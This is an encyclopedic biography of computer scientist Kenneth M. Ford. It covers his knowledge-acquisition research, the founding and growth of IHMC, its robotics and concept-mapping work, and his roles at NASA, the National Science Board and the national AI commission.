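# Kenneth M. Ford: A Career in AI Research, from Tulane to the Founding of IHMC

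## Education and early research on expert systems

Kenneth M. Ford (born 1955) is an American computer scientist who has spent decades building AI systems and the institutions that produce them. In 1990 he co-founded the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a not-for-profit research institute in Pensacola, and he led it until January 2025 except for a period at NASA in the late 1990s. He has advised the US government on AI and doubts predictions that AI will end in catastrophe.

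### From the Navy to a computer science faculty

The US Navy sent Ford to Pensacola, where he reported for duty in 1981. According to *High-Tech, Low-Carb*, a Florida Trend profile of him, he had first gone to Washington to plead against the transfer, bringing a crate of lobsters for the officer in charge. He received his first degree, in management, from New Hampshire College in 1982 according to the profile, or in 1983 according to other sources.

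He then took a master's degree at the University of West Florida (UWF) in Pensacola, whose alumni page *Dr. Ken Ford* lists him in the class of 1984. Florida Trend gives the subject as systems science, while some biographies give computer science. Sources also disagree about the year of his PhD in computer science from Tulane University in New Orleans. *Amped up for artificial intelligence* (2017), an article in Tulane's magazine, dates it to 1987, and Florida Trend to 1988. Tulane's date is probably more reliable, though it comes from a magazine feature rather than a degree record.

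Ford met Alberto Cañas, the computer scientist with whom he later founded IHMC, at Tulane, and both men joined the UWF faculty. Ford became an assistant professor there in 1988 and a full professor in 1997. He has described UWF as a "gutsy" university that supported interdisciplinary work before such work was fashionable. His early collaborators included a psychologist and a science education specialist, which was unusual for a computer scientist at the time.

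### Expert systems and the knowledge bottleneck

Ford's early research was on expert systems, the branch of AI that attracted much of the commercial interest in the 1980s. An expert system is a program that reproduces a specialist's judgments using rules and facts obtained from that specialist. The rules usually take an "if/then" form, as Ernest Garcia and colleagues explained in a 2001 paper on heart scans, and are meant to capture how experts reach their interpretations.

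MYCIN, a well-known expert system, recommended antibiotics. One of its rules ran roughly as follows: if the drug is tetracycline and the patient is younger than eight, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) against using it. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and discolors the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. It also leaves out the value judgment that stained teeth are bad enough to rule the drug out, which might be different if the infection resisted every other antibiotic. Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues used this rule in *Beyond the Repertory Grid* (1993) to show how much a short line of code can leave out. To handle the exceptions, a programmer has to go back to the doctor and add further conditions, one combination at a time.

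Getting an expert's knowledge into a form that a program can use is called knowledge acquisition, and it was the bottleneck in building expert systems. Running the rules was comparatively easy, but obtaining them meant long interviews between the specialist and a "knowledge engineer", and specialists are often poor at explaining their own skill. A radiologist may see at a glance that a scan is abnormal but be unable to say how. Gaines and Shaw, in *Knowledge Acquisition Tools based on Personal Construct Psychology*, described the task as understanding how the concepts behind an expert's performance relate to the computational structures that could emulate it.

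Brian Gaines and Mildred Shaw suggested in 1980 that a technique from psychology might help. A few years later, John Boose of Boeing independently reported success with it in industry. By the end of Ford's time at Tulane, Shaw and Gaines (1987) reported in *KITTEN* that such tools were widely used for rapid prototyping of industrial expert systems. Ford and his colleagues built on this existing approach by adding a theory of why the rules it produced deserved confidence, and later a richer set of tools.

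### How the method works

The technique came from the American psychologist George Kelly, who thought that ordinary people behave much like scientists. They form hypotheses about what will happen, act on them, and revise them when the predictions fail. They do this using categories Kelly called personal constructs, which are ways in which at least two things are alike and differ from a third, such as "polite or rude". Each construct has a limited "range of convenience", the set of things it can usefully be applied to. "Polite or rude" is useful for describing people but not bridges. Kelly held that any event is open to many interpretations, but that some lead to better predictions than others.

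To find an expert's constructs, the interviewer presents three cases and asks how two of them are alike and unlike the third. In a cardiology example from Bradshaw and colleagues, a physician compares a normal heart, a cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle) and a case of ischemia (restricted blood supply), and might reply that only the ischemia produces a "blue finger" on the scan. That contrast becomes a scale on which the expert rates every case, and the interviewer then presents another three cases. The result is a repertory grid, a table with the cases across the top, the contrasts down the side and a rating in each cell.

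Most experts would readily list relevant terms on their own. But in the experience of Bradshaw and colleagues, free listing produced less interesting terms, many of which described the cases without helping to distinguish them. Comparing cases two at a time tended to produce contrasts that applied to little beyond that pair.

This small grid is an invented example. A car mechanic has compared four faults and rated each from 1 to 3 on three contrasts.

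| Contrast | Worn brake pads | Failing wheel bearing | Loose exhaust | Slipping fan belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from elsewhere (1) or from a wheel (3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise constant (1) or comes and goes (3) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Repair can wait (1) or is needed today (3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The program first turns the ratings into ones and zeros. Suppose that only a 3 counts as a clear yes. Reading across the rows, "from a wheel" becomes 1100, "comes and goes" becomes 1010 and "needed today" becomes 1101. The program then looks for overlap between the rows. For a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", a simple measure is

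(number of cases that are both A and B) ÷ (number of cases that are A).

Two faults make a noise at a wheel, and both need repair today, so "if the noise comes from a wheel, repair the car today" scores 2/2, or 1. Turned round, the hypothesis does worse. Three faults need repair today and only two of them are at a wheel, which gives 2/3. "If the noise comes and goes, repair the car today" scores 1/2. With a threshold of 1, the program would offer this candidate rule:

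*If the noise comes from a wheel, then repair the car today.*

Two cases are weak support for a rule. The mechanic may object that a loose hubcap also rattles at the wheel, yet its repair can wait for weeks. Adding the hubcap as a fifth column lowers the score to 2/3, and the mechanic then has to think of a contrast that separates hubcaps from bearings. A bad rule can be as useful as a good one because it prompts the expert to say something new.

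### Ravens, relevance and NICOD

The loose exhaust had no effect on the winning rule's score. It makes no noise at a wheel, so it seems irrelevant. That irrelevance is surprisingly hard to justify in formal logic. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a white handkerchief is a non-black non-raven. By that reasoning, the handkerchief confirms the claim about ravens, which almost everyone finds absurd.

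The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had replied that a generalization has a range of relevance, and that only things inside the range count as evidence for or against it. Normally these are the things that fall under its first term, in this case ravens. His reply left open how to determine the range in practice. Ford and the psychologist Jack Adams-Webber proposed using Kelly's range of convenience. A repertory grid already records how a particular expert applies each contrast to each case, so a program can work out from the grid which cases bear on a hypothesis.

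One drawback is that evidence becomes relative to a person, so two experts with different grids may have different evidence for the same sentence. Ford and Adams-Webber accepted this because people differ over what is relevant and change their minds about it, and they thought no purely formal rule would capture that.

*An approach to knowledge acquisition based on the structure of personal construct systems* (Ford, Petry and colleagues, 1991) set out the theory and presented NICOD, a program that applied it. (Frederick Petry, the second author, may have been Ford's doctoral adviser, but co-authorship alone does not establish this.) The paper introduced the "α-plane", a way of splitting graded ratings into yes-or-no values, as the cut-off at 3 did in the mechanic's grid. The resulting strings of ones and zeros then feed into the incidence calculus, Alan Bundy's method of probabilistic reasoning.

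The program keeps the strings instead of reducing them to single probabilities, which preserves how often two descriptions are true together. In the mechanic's grid, "from a wheel" and "comes and goes" are each true of half the cases. Given only those two probabilities, both could be true together in anywhere from none to half of the cases. The strings 1100 and 1010 share a single 1, so both are true in one case in four.

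Ford and colleagues tried NICOD on mammography and reported that it brought out useful rules of thumb that the radiologists had been unable to articulate otherwise. This is the developers' own assessment, and it does not address how accurately a program using those rules would read mammograms.

### ICONKAT and the cardiology system

At UWF, Ford's group developed NICOD's successor, ICONKAT, the Integrated Constructivist Knowledge Acquisition Tool. It kept the grids and the method of deriving rules from them, and added concept maps, diagrams in which labeled links join concepts into statements. The map gave an overview of the subject and showed where there was enough detail to justify a grid. ICONKAT also added GridNet, which used a small neural network to cluster cases based on an expert's first ratings. The expert then tried to say what the cases in each cluster had in common. Bradshaw and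 colleagues credited this step with uncovering some of the pivotal distinctions in the group's largest application.

That application was NUCES, the Nuclear Cardiology Expert System. It dealt with "first pass" images, which show abnormal movement of the heart wall. Doctors make these images by injecting a radioactive tracer and recording its passage through the heart. The group's expert had written a book on the technology, but when the researchers began to map his knowledge, they found concepts that neither the book nor their interviews had fully brought out.

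Much of what he knew consisted of private visual analogies. He looked for "blue fingers", "bull's-eyes" and "ice cream cones" in the images, and these became contrasts in his grid. The published version covers eight conditions, from a normal heart to severe dysfunction of the left ventricle, and six contrasts. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, he did not put the most important diagnostic sign, the blue finger, into words until he had completed a grid. In that grid, the ratings for blue fingers and asynchronous motion are identical in all eight columns. A program that looks for overlap would therefore generate a rule in each direction, though the match could equally mean that one contrast is redundant.

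NUCES constructed a diagnosis from the images and numerical data about the patient, drawing on a case library, an image database and a base of knowledge about diseases. The way it explained its diagnoses was more original. Expert systems of the period typically explained a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied or displaying a prepared text. A patent on the NUCES explanation system, *Concept map-based multimedia computer system for facilitating user understanding of a domain of knowledge*, describes another approach. A doctor who asks for an explanation goes straight to the relevant part of the expert's concept map. Icons on the map open articles, sample images, recordings of the expert talking, the grid itself, or further maps, which the doctor can browse until satisfied. In effect, the researchers kept the model they had built during the interviews, while other projects discarded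 theirs after translating it into code.

These accounts do not make clear how accurately NUCES diagnosed patients. Turner and Andrews (1997) tested a related program, InSPECTA, which reused the NUCES explanation system but read a different type of heart scan. *A Model of Expert Inspection of SPECT Heart Images* reports that the order in which InSPECTA inspected images fit the expert's reasonably well, but that its diagnoses "lagged well behind" his performance. Turner and Andrews also tested novices, who classified individual images much as the expert did but grouped them inconsistently. This could be a problem for any system that relies on its user to enter what the images show, because even flawless rules would be applied to a beginner's description of the scan.

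### "Knowledge Acquisition as Modeling"

*Beyond the Repertory Grid* is a chapter in *Knowledge Acquisition as Modeling* (1993), a book on this line of research that Ford edited with Jeffrey Bradshaw of Boeing. The book's title rejects the idea of "expertise transfer". Earlier researchers had often used that phrase, and Boose had called his first program the Expertise Transfer System. It suggests that the expert already has the knowledge in finished form and the engineer only has to move it. Ford and his co-authors held that expert and engineer construct a model together, and that some of what ends up in the model did not exist as explicit knowledge beforehand. Their best evidence is the blue finger, but it is only one case. A defender of transfer could say that the expert had the knowledge all along and lacked only the words, though even then, asking him for his rules would not have been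 enough.

Ford's group went further and argued that expertise is social. A physician is an expert, they wrote, because a constituency of patients and colleagues regards the physician as one. The expert's procedures need only help those people manage their uncertainty and need not be empirically valid in a strict sense, as plenty of past medical practice was not. This position is hard to defend for a diagnostic program, since a patient either has ischemia or does not. Kelly's theory partly addresses this problem because it ranks interpretations by how well they predict. Still, a faithful model of one cardiologist will reproduce that cardiologist's mistakes, and the grid alone provides no way to detect them.

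The modeling view led Ford and Adams-Webber to warn that blending several experts' models can produce a system less expert than any of them, because it averages away the personal distinctions that made each one good. The better the model of the first expert, the harder it is to add a second. They usually preferred to build a separate knowledge base for each expert. Aquinas, a program by Boose and Bradshaw, consulted such models side by side and showed the user the opinion that differed most from the rest.

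## Founding and building IHMC

### An office in the computer center

Ford and Cañas wanted a laboratory that was outside any academic department and did not require its researchers to teach. They planned to recruit from several fields and develop technology that enhances human ability. According to Florida Trend, the Navy and the National Science Foundation gave them exploratory grants to work out the idea. A group of senior academics whom Ford calls the "graybeards" joined them and began looking for a home for the laboratory. An admiral suggested Pensacola, where both founders already taught.

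The institute opened in 1990 as a research unit of UWF. Hammer (2016), in *EntreCon 2016*, recalls that Morris Marx, then UWF's president, took him to see its early quarters, an office at the back of the campus computer center not much bigger than a storage room. Marx said many of the ideas people brought him were unworkable or too expensive. Ford instead proposed one manageable step at a time, completed it, and came back with the next.

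Accounts differ over who founded the institute. Florida Trend's *Research* (2004) and 850 Business Magazine's *Pensacola's Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* name Ford and Cañas, while others add the psychologist Bruce Dunn. Official descriptions tend to mention only Ford. The Florida Board of Governors' *Institute for Human and Machine Cognition*, a summary on the state university system's site, calls him "the Institute's founder and CEO", as does his profile in the University of West Florida's *IHMC Research Scientists*. Dunn's absence from these texts is weak evidence that he wasn't a founder, since they also leave out Cañas, whose role nobody disputes.

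### Staff and money

In *The AI Problem*, a 2004 interview with Astrobiology Magazine, Ford said that IHMC was "not a traditional machine intelligence laboratory", although five of its researchers were fellows of the main American AI society. He counted the human user as part of the system and wanted to improve how the two performed together. That required people who understood users as well as machines, so computer scientists worked alongside psychologists, physicians, social scientists and philosophers. Patrick Hayes and Clark Glymour, with whom Ford wrote about the aims of AI, were among the early researchers.

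The projects were similarly varied. In 2004 they included a free-floating robotic assistant for astronauts, a redesigned cockpit display called OZ, and Chester, an animated pill that gave advice about medicines. Federal agencies paid for nearly all of them, and the Defense Department and NASA were the largest customers.

Florida's *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2003), which legislative staff prepared when the institute sought independence, reports that IHMC expected to spend $8.0 million from contracts and grants in 2002–03 and $2.2 million from the state. Contracts and grants would therefore cover nearly four-fifths of its spending. The larger totals in the table below probably include awards that ran over several years.

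| Date | Staff | Funding or activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Two UWF faculty members | Exploratory grants | Hammer; Florida Trend |
| 2002–03 | 98 | Over $23 million in current funding | Florida House of Representatives |
| 2004 | About 115 | 30 to 40 projects | Florida Trend |
| 2008 or later | Not given | Over $25 million in current funding | Florida Board of Governors |
| 2016 | 120 | New $8 million building | Hammer |

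Most of the institute's staff growth came in its first 14 years. After that it mainly added facilities, opening a second site in Ocala in 2010 and a three-story building in Pensacola in 2016. It also continued to seek state money, and a Florida Board of Governors (2014) budget document records a request for $3.5 million to expand both sites.

Florida Trend credits Ford with bringing in $25 million of federal research money over his career. IHMC spent $8 million of grant and contract money in a single year, a rate at which $25 million would last about three years, so his colleagues must have won most of its funding.

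### Leaving the university

While it was part of UWF, IHMC was one of 512 research centers and institutes in Florida's public universities. Universities charge overhead on such centers' research contracts and return only part of it to the centers. IHMC's director had reported directly to UWF's president since 1999, but the university still controlled contracts, hiring and patents.

The legislature changed this in 2003. Four House committees and subcommittees approved the bill with no votes against, and the governor signed it on July 16, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 315* (2003). The new corporation's founding articles and its agreement with UWF still needed approval, and they came before the state university system's governing board in July 2004, as shown in the Florida Board of Governors' *Agreement with Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Inc* (2004). This delay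 probably explains why some sources date IHMC's independence to 2003 and others to 2004.

The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* (2003) created a not-for-profit corporation with an unpaid board of 15. UWF's president and the chair of its trustees each have a seat, or may send someone in their place. Nine seats go to members of the public who work for neither the state nor its universities. State leaders and UWF's chair chose the first appointed members, and the board chooses their successors. The board also appoints the chief executive, who controls the budget, staff and laboratory space, subject to the board's approval.

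IHMC gained the right to hold patents in its own name and an exemption from the state's purchasing rules. It still counts as an arm of the state in lawsuits, which limits its liability. The act made it subject to Florida's open-records and open-meetings laws.

UWF kept considerable power over IHMC, which may not award degrees or offer courses for credit without the university's approval. If the agreement between them ends, UWF takes ownership of the property it leased to IHMC and of any facilities the institute has acquired since. The ownership clause was still in the statute in early 2025, and read literally, it would apply to buildings IHMC built long after it left the university.

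Ford told Florida Trend in 2004 that the main benefit of separating from UWF was "entrepreneurial flexibility" in making research agreements, licensing technology and hiring. Two UWF trustees also spoke in favor. K.C. Clark expected more private and federal contracts, and JoAnn Morgan, a longtime NASA executive, thought IHMC would compete better for grants. John Cavanaugh, UWF's president at the time of the separation, later credited Ford with making Pensacola a research destination.

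All of these speakers had ties to one side or the other, and none of them mentioned a cost. The House analysts, however, wrote that UWF stood to lose some of the recurring state money in its budget, as well as research overhead and any future income from patents. They could not estimate any of these losses, but as an example of what a patent can be worth, they noted that Gatorade had earned the University of Florida more than $61.5 million since 1973.

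The University of West Florida (UWF) and IHMC continued their partnership after the separation. UWF's *Request to Offer a New Degree Program* proposed a doctorate in intelligent systems and robotics for fall 2019, with IHMC researchers as mentors and dissertation supervisors. It projected seven students in the first year and 35 by the fifth. Ford said in UWF's *Intelligent Systems and Robotics* that he had "envisioned a program like this for a long time". Supervising a few doctoral students in one's own laboratory differs from the compulsory teaching that IHMC's founders had wanted to avoid.

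### CmapTools

The best-known software from IHMC's early decades is CmapTools, a program for drawing concept maps. Joseph Novak, a science educator at Cornell University, developed these diagrams with his students in the 1970s and later joined IHMC. Ford's group had used concept maps in NUCES, its heart-scan system, before CmapTools made them available to people with no programming skill.

A user double-clicks to create a box, types in a concept, and drags an arrow to a second box. The program puts question marks on the arrow until the user replaces them with linking words. Novak called the resulting statement a proposition. If a pupil links "seasons" to "distance from the Sun" with the words "result from", the teacher can see exactly which common mistake the pupil has made. An unlabeled line would show only that the pupil thought the two concepts were related.

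Icons on a map can open other material, as they did in NUCES. Users can store maps on a shared server, where several people can edit one together, and the program can publish a map as a web page. It can also use a map to improve a web search. A search for "Mercury" alone might return pages about the planet, the metal or the god, but the surrounding concepts on the map usually make clear which one the user means.

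IHMC gave its concept-mapping software, CmapTools, to schools for free. In the mid-2000s, Panama's government began a program to bring concept mapping to about 1,000 public elementary schools using the software. Scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center used it to build a large collection of linked concept maps about Mars.

CmapTools was mainly Cañas's project. Ford helped develop the earlier concept-map systems and co-wrote papers with Cañas in the 1990s on software for sharing knowledge between schools, but he did not co-write the 2004 paper that introduced CmapTools to researchers. Cañas also started an international conference series on concept mapping that year. According to IHMC, the conference first met in Pamplona, Spain.

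### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

IHMC became much more widely known through the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, set up the competition after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where radiation kept people out of parts of the plant. It wanted robots that could enter such places and use tools and controls made for humans.

| Stage | Tasks | IHMC's score | Place |
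|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual challenge, June 2013 | In simulation: drive a vehicle, cross rough ground, connect a hose and open a valve | 52 of 60 | 1st |
| Trials, December 2013 | Eight separate tasks, including a ladder, doors, debris, valves and cutting through a wall | 20 of 32 | 2nd |
| Finals, June 2015 | Eight tasks in one run of up to an hour, from driving a vehicle to climbing stairs | 8 of 8, in 50 min 26 s | 2nd |

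The first stage tested only software. Twenty-six teams qualified for it, and the leading teams won the use of Atlas, a humanoid robot about six feet tall built by Boston Dynamics. IHMC then had to make the heavy robot walk on two legs without falling.

Its method relied on the "capture point", the spot on the ground where a robot would have to put its foot to come to a stop. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on top of a leg,

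capture point = x + v × √(h/g),

where x is the position of the robot's center of mass, v its forward speed, h the height of the center of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). With its center of mass one meter up and moving at half a meter per second, the robot has a capture point about 16 centimeters ahead of that center. If the point lies under the foot already on the ground, the robot can stop by shifting its weight. If it lies beyond the foot, the robot must take another step or fall. IHMC's software recalculated the point continuously and used it to control each step.

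A human operator made many of the larger decisions. The operator saw a three-dimensional picture of the scene from the robot's sensors, chose where the robot should step or reach, and checked the planned movement before the robot carried it out. This was a practical test of Ford's principle that the human is part of the system. DARPA made the test harder at the finals by cutting most of the radio link for up to 30 seconds at a time while the robots worked indoors.

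On the first day of the finals, IHMC's Atlas fell several times and suffered serious structural damage. The team repaired it, and on the second day the robot completed all eight tasks. Only KAIST, a South Korean university, finished faster, in 44 minutes 28 seconds. IHMC placed first among the American teams and, according to Tulane University, won $1 million.

KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels, and the third-place robot, from Carnegie Mellon University, moved on tracks. IHMC's was the only one of the three to walk the whole course on two legs. IHMC also beat every other team that used an Atlas, in both the 2013 trials and the finals. Since those teams had much the same hardware, the results are good evidence of the quality of IHMC's software and operators.

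The roboticist Jerry Pratt, who had helped develop the capture-point method, led the team, and Matthew Johnson was responsible for much of the work on how operator and robot shared control. Ford contributed as head of the institute that employed them. Hammer counts Ford's ability to attract such people to Pensacola among his greatest achievements, and judging by the challenge, that seems fair.

### Human performance research

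IHMC later worked on extending people's physical abilities as well. It built powered exoskeletons that help paralyzed people walk, and studied diet, aging and physical resilience. Ford's advocacy of a high-fat, very low-carbohydrate diet brought this work public attention. According to WUWF's *IHMC adds new biomedical research complex* (2024), the institute opened a $40 million complex for health and performance research in downtown Pensacola in June 2024, with Marcas Bamman directing the research. Part of the money came from a fund that distributes BP's payments for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

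### The handover to Morley Stone

Ford stepped down as chief executive in January 2025 and took emeritus status. His successor, Morley Stone, had been IHMC's chief strategic partnership officer. Stone is a biochemist who had earlier been chief technology officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory and head of research at Ohio State University. He called the course Ford had set "thoughtful and purposeful" and promised to maintain the institute's commitment to collaboration (*Dr. Ken Ford steps down as IHMC CEO*, Rick's Blog).

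IHMC gained more legal independence soon afterwards. The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 312* (2025), which took effect on July 1, 2025, changed the make-up of IHMC's board and let the board authorize subsidiaries without asking the state university system. The original bill, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* (2025), also proposed that IHMC, rather than UWF's trustees, certify each year that the institute was complying with the law.

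In 2026 IHMC has more than 120 researchers and staff in Pensacola and Ocala, about as many as a decade earlier. Robotics remains central to its work. According to Rick's Blog's *IHMC’s Nadia wins 2025 Humanoid Robotics Industry Award*, the institute retired its humanoid robot Nadia in fall 2025 in favor of a successor, Alex. IHMC intends Alex to explore buildings and work outdoors in cities where it would be too dangerous to send people. The Office of Naval Research is supporting the project.

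## Government service: NASA, the National Science Board and the AI commission

Ford's one long absence from IHMC began in January 1997, when NASA asked him to develop and direct its Center of Excellence in Information Technology at the Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. He returned to Pensacola after about two years but continued to advise the government part-time on science funding, space exploration and, eventually, AI.

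### The center of excellence at Ames

A NASA center of excellence was a responsibility that headquarters gave to an existing site. The *Ames Research Center FY00 Implementation Plan* (2000) defines it as agency-wide leadership in one area of technology, with a duty to be the best in NASA at it and, if possible, the best in the world. Ames was assigned information technology because of its long record in computer science and its location.

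The center was about eight months old when NASA approached Ford, and Tulane University's *Kenneth M. Ford* describes it as new. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, had announced it in May 1996. Jack Hansen directed it before Ford, according to *Atmosphere of Freedom*, a history of Ames (Bugos, 2014).

Ford was also associate director of Ames, with responsibility for information technology. Steven Zornetzer, a neurobiologist from the Office of Naval Research, ran operations, and Aviation Week's *NASA's Ames Research Center* announced both appointments together. Ford had introduced Zornetzer to Harry McDonald, the director of Ames, who was looking for someone who understood both Washington and advanced research. That introduction is Ford's best-documented contribution at Ames. Zornetzer took charge of 700 people, with authority to hire 100 more, during the internet boom. He attracted computer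 scientists, including Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, by offering them interesting problems and the freedom to work on them.

It is unclear how much money Ford controlled. The closest figures date from just after his time and cover only one program, Intelligent Systems. *Ames information technology hits new heights* (Ames Astrogram, 1999) reports that Zornetzer expected an increase of $18 million for the program in fiscal year 2000, growing to $40 million the year after, with about half the money going to institutions outside Ames. Ames also led the consolidation of NASA's supercomputers. An inventory found 40, which had cost $300 million, and Ames began matching each job to a suitable machine.

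The center's research had three main strands: automated reasoning for spacecraft, high-performance computing, and human-centered computing, which was already Ford's subject at IHMC. The Ames plan calls the products of human-centered computing "cognitive prostheses", Ford's term, and compares them to the steam shovel as a "muscular prosthesis". The plan dates from after he left, so his ideas seem to have stayed in use there. In *Information Technology at NASA*, the abstract of a talk, Ford (1998) described his colleagues as "making computational machines to extend human reach further than ever before".

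Some of the work was unrelated to space. Charles Jorgensen's group at Ames developed a neural network for flight control that relearned six times a second how its airplane was handling. If part of a wing broke off, the network was meant to adjust the controls so that the plane still responded to the pilot almost normally. In test flights, an F-15 fighter handled at least as well with the network as with the conventional controller.

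### Remote Agent

The most famous result from the center was Remote Agent, the first AI program to take primary control of a spacecraft. Controllers on Earth normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. If a part fails, the craft usually shuts down nonessential systems and waits for instructions, which wastes time when it is millions of miles away. Remote Agent accepted goals instead, and its three programs worked out how to meet them.

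A planner turned the goals into a schedule that stayed within the limits on power, time and equipment. An executive carried out the schedule, breaking each step into detailed commands and trying another method if one failed. The third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults using a model of how the spacecraft's parts behaved when they worked and when they broke. When the sensor readings did not match the model's predictions, Livingstone searched for the most likely set of faults that would explain them, and then for a way to keep the spacecraft operating.

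Suppose a small steering thruster sticks shut. The executive orders a turn, and the craft turns less than it should. A blocked thruster would explain the shortfall, so Livingstone recommends a way of steering that doesn't need that thruster. An expert system of the kind Ford had built in the 1980s would have needed a hand-written rule connecting that symptom to that fault. Livingstone could work out the fault from the description of the parts, even for combinations of faults its programmers had never considered. It could still make mistakes if the description was inaccurate.

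NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies, and Remote Agent took control of it on May 17, 1999. The next day a timing error left two parts of the executive waiting for each other, and the engine failed to shut off on schedule. Controllers stopped the experiment and prepared a shorter one for May 21. By that afternoon Remote Agent had planned operations on board, carried them out, and diagnosed and recovered from three simulated failures, including a stuck thruster. The Ames plan accurately reports that the test met every objective but doesn't mention the interruption.

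Bugos also credits Remote Agent with guiding the probe past the asteroid Braille in July 1999. He probably confused Remote Agent with AutoNav, a separate navigation program on the same spacecraft. The Ames plan, written six months after the flyby, lists only the May test among Remote Agent's achievements.

Ford was involved with Remote Agent as a senior manager and did not design the software. Researchers in the Computational Sciences Division at Ames built it with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's center for planetary probes, and had started before he arrived. Ames counted it among the achievements of the center of excellence, and Ford deserves some credit for supporting that kind of work.

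He may have left NASA by the time it flew. Accounts differ on whether he left in 1998 or 1999, but 1999 is better supported. He was still at Ames in the second half of 1998, and Tulane University says he returned to IHMC in the year he received NASA's Outstanding Leadership Medal, which was awarded in July 1999. Other biographical accounts say he spent two years at Ames. Counted from January 1997, that would mean he left in early 1999, a few months before the test. Zornetzer was leading the center by January 2000.

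### The National Science Board

President George W. Bush nominated Ford to the National Science Board in October 2002, and the Senate confirmed him the following March. The board sets policy for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, and advises the president and Congress on science. It consists of 24 members appointed to six-year terms and the foundation's director. Ford served until 2008.

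His most visible work there was on hurricanes. The board set up a task force on hurricane science and engineering after the storms of 2004 and 2005, including Ivan, which badly damaged Pensacola, and Katrina. Ford led it with Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist at the University of Oklahoma. Their report, *Hurricane Warning*, came out in January 2007 and called for a national research initiative costing about $300 million a year.

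The task force argued that the country spent too little on hurricane research relative to the damage hurricanes did, and that it divided the money among agencies with no common plan. It wanted better forecasts of how quickly a storm would strengthen, which had improved much less than forecasts of its path. It also wanted research on buildings, evacuation and how people respond to warnings. An accurate forecast saves few lives if people don't believe it or can't leave. Members of Congress introduced bills to create the initiative, but none became law.

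Ford also sat on the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board from 2005 to 2009 and joined the Defense Science Board for a two-year term in February 2012.

### NASA's advisory council and the end of Constellation

Ford had meanwhile become involved with NASA again. In 2004 President Bush directed the agency to return astronauts to the Moon, and NASA asked IHMC to independently assess the technologies this would require. Ford told Astrobiology Magazine that the institute would also advise on how to bring the best researchers and engineers into the effort. The program that followed, Constellation, was to build new rockets and a crew capsule to replace the space shuttle.

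In June 2007 Ford joined the NASA Advisory Council, which advises the agency's administrator on programs, plans and finances. He became its chairman on October 16, 2008, succeeding the Apollo 17 astronaut Harrison Schmitt, and served until October 2011, according to *Ken Ford talks about AI, its critics, and research at IHMC* (2017), an episode of IHMC's own podcast, STEM-Talk.

Constellation was already in trouble when Ford represented the council at a 2009 U.S. House hearing on NASA's budget. John Marshall of the agency's safety panel warned there that a recent cut of more than $500 million had made the exploration schedule impossible to meet. Marshall also thought that flying the shuttle longer without extra money would take funds from its successor and risk another accident.

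A separate committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, reviewed the program that year. It concluded that Constellation was unlikely to reach the International Space Station before the station's planned end, or the Moon for about 20 years. Augustine (2010) wrote in *Statement from Norman Augustine* that the root cause was that NASA had more work than its budget could cover. President Obama proposed canceling Constellation on February 1, 2010.

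The council met two and a half weeks later. Charles Bolden, NASA's new administrator, had been reorganizing it since the previous fall, and this was the first meeting that all its committee chairs attended. Ford told SpaceNews that he was "very excited about the council's new structure". Bolden, also quoted by SpaceNews, expected the council to advise him on the important decisions of the coming months.

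At the April meeting of the council's science committee, its chairman, Wesley Huntress, welcomed the new plan's additional money for NASA and its timetable for reaching new destinations (Zimmermann, 2010). The committee had by then sent Bolden three recommendations. The House Science Committee (2010) was less satisfied and held a hearing in May to examine whether the plan was feasible and affordable. In October Congress passed a compromise that kept the Orion crew capsule and ordered a new heavy rocket. The White House and Congress decided to end Constellation, and there is no good reason to attribute that decision to Ford or his council.

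The council had a clearer effect on planetary defense, the effort to find asteroids that might hit Earth and stop them. In October 2010, a task force that reported to the council, led by the former astronauts Rusty Schweickart and Tom Jones, recommended that NASA open a planetary defense office. It also proposed spending $250 million to $300 million a year for a decade on finding asteroids and testing ways to deflect them.

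NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, more than four years after Ford had left the council. NASA budgeted about $50 million that year for finding asteroids and planetary defense, over ten times what it had spent on such work in 2009 but only a fifth of the lower figure the task force had proposed. NASA's inspector general had criticized the agency's asteroid program in 2014, so the council's advice was probably one of several causes.

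In August 2010, while Ford was chairman, NASA gave him its Distinguished Public Service Medal. The medal is the agency's highest honor for people outside the government, though STEM-Talk calls it simply the agency's highest honor.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security and defense. Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce chose one. Ford joined that year, though it is unclear who chose him. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman.

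The commission published its final report, more than 750 pages long, on March 1, 2021. It warned that the country was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an era of AI, and saw China as the main rival. The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the Defense Department spending $8 billion a year on AI research. They also wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026.

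Congress and successive administrations adopted some of the commission's main proposals, often in a weaker form:

| Proposal in 2021 | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 | Not reached |
| A 40% tax credit for building chip factories | Congress passed a 25% credit in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025 |
| A National Technology Foundation | Not created, but the National Science Foundation opened a technology directorate in 2022 |
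| Shared computing power and data for academic AI researchers | The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 |
| A US Digital Service Academy to train government technologists | Not created |
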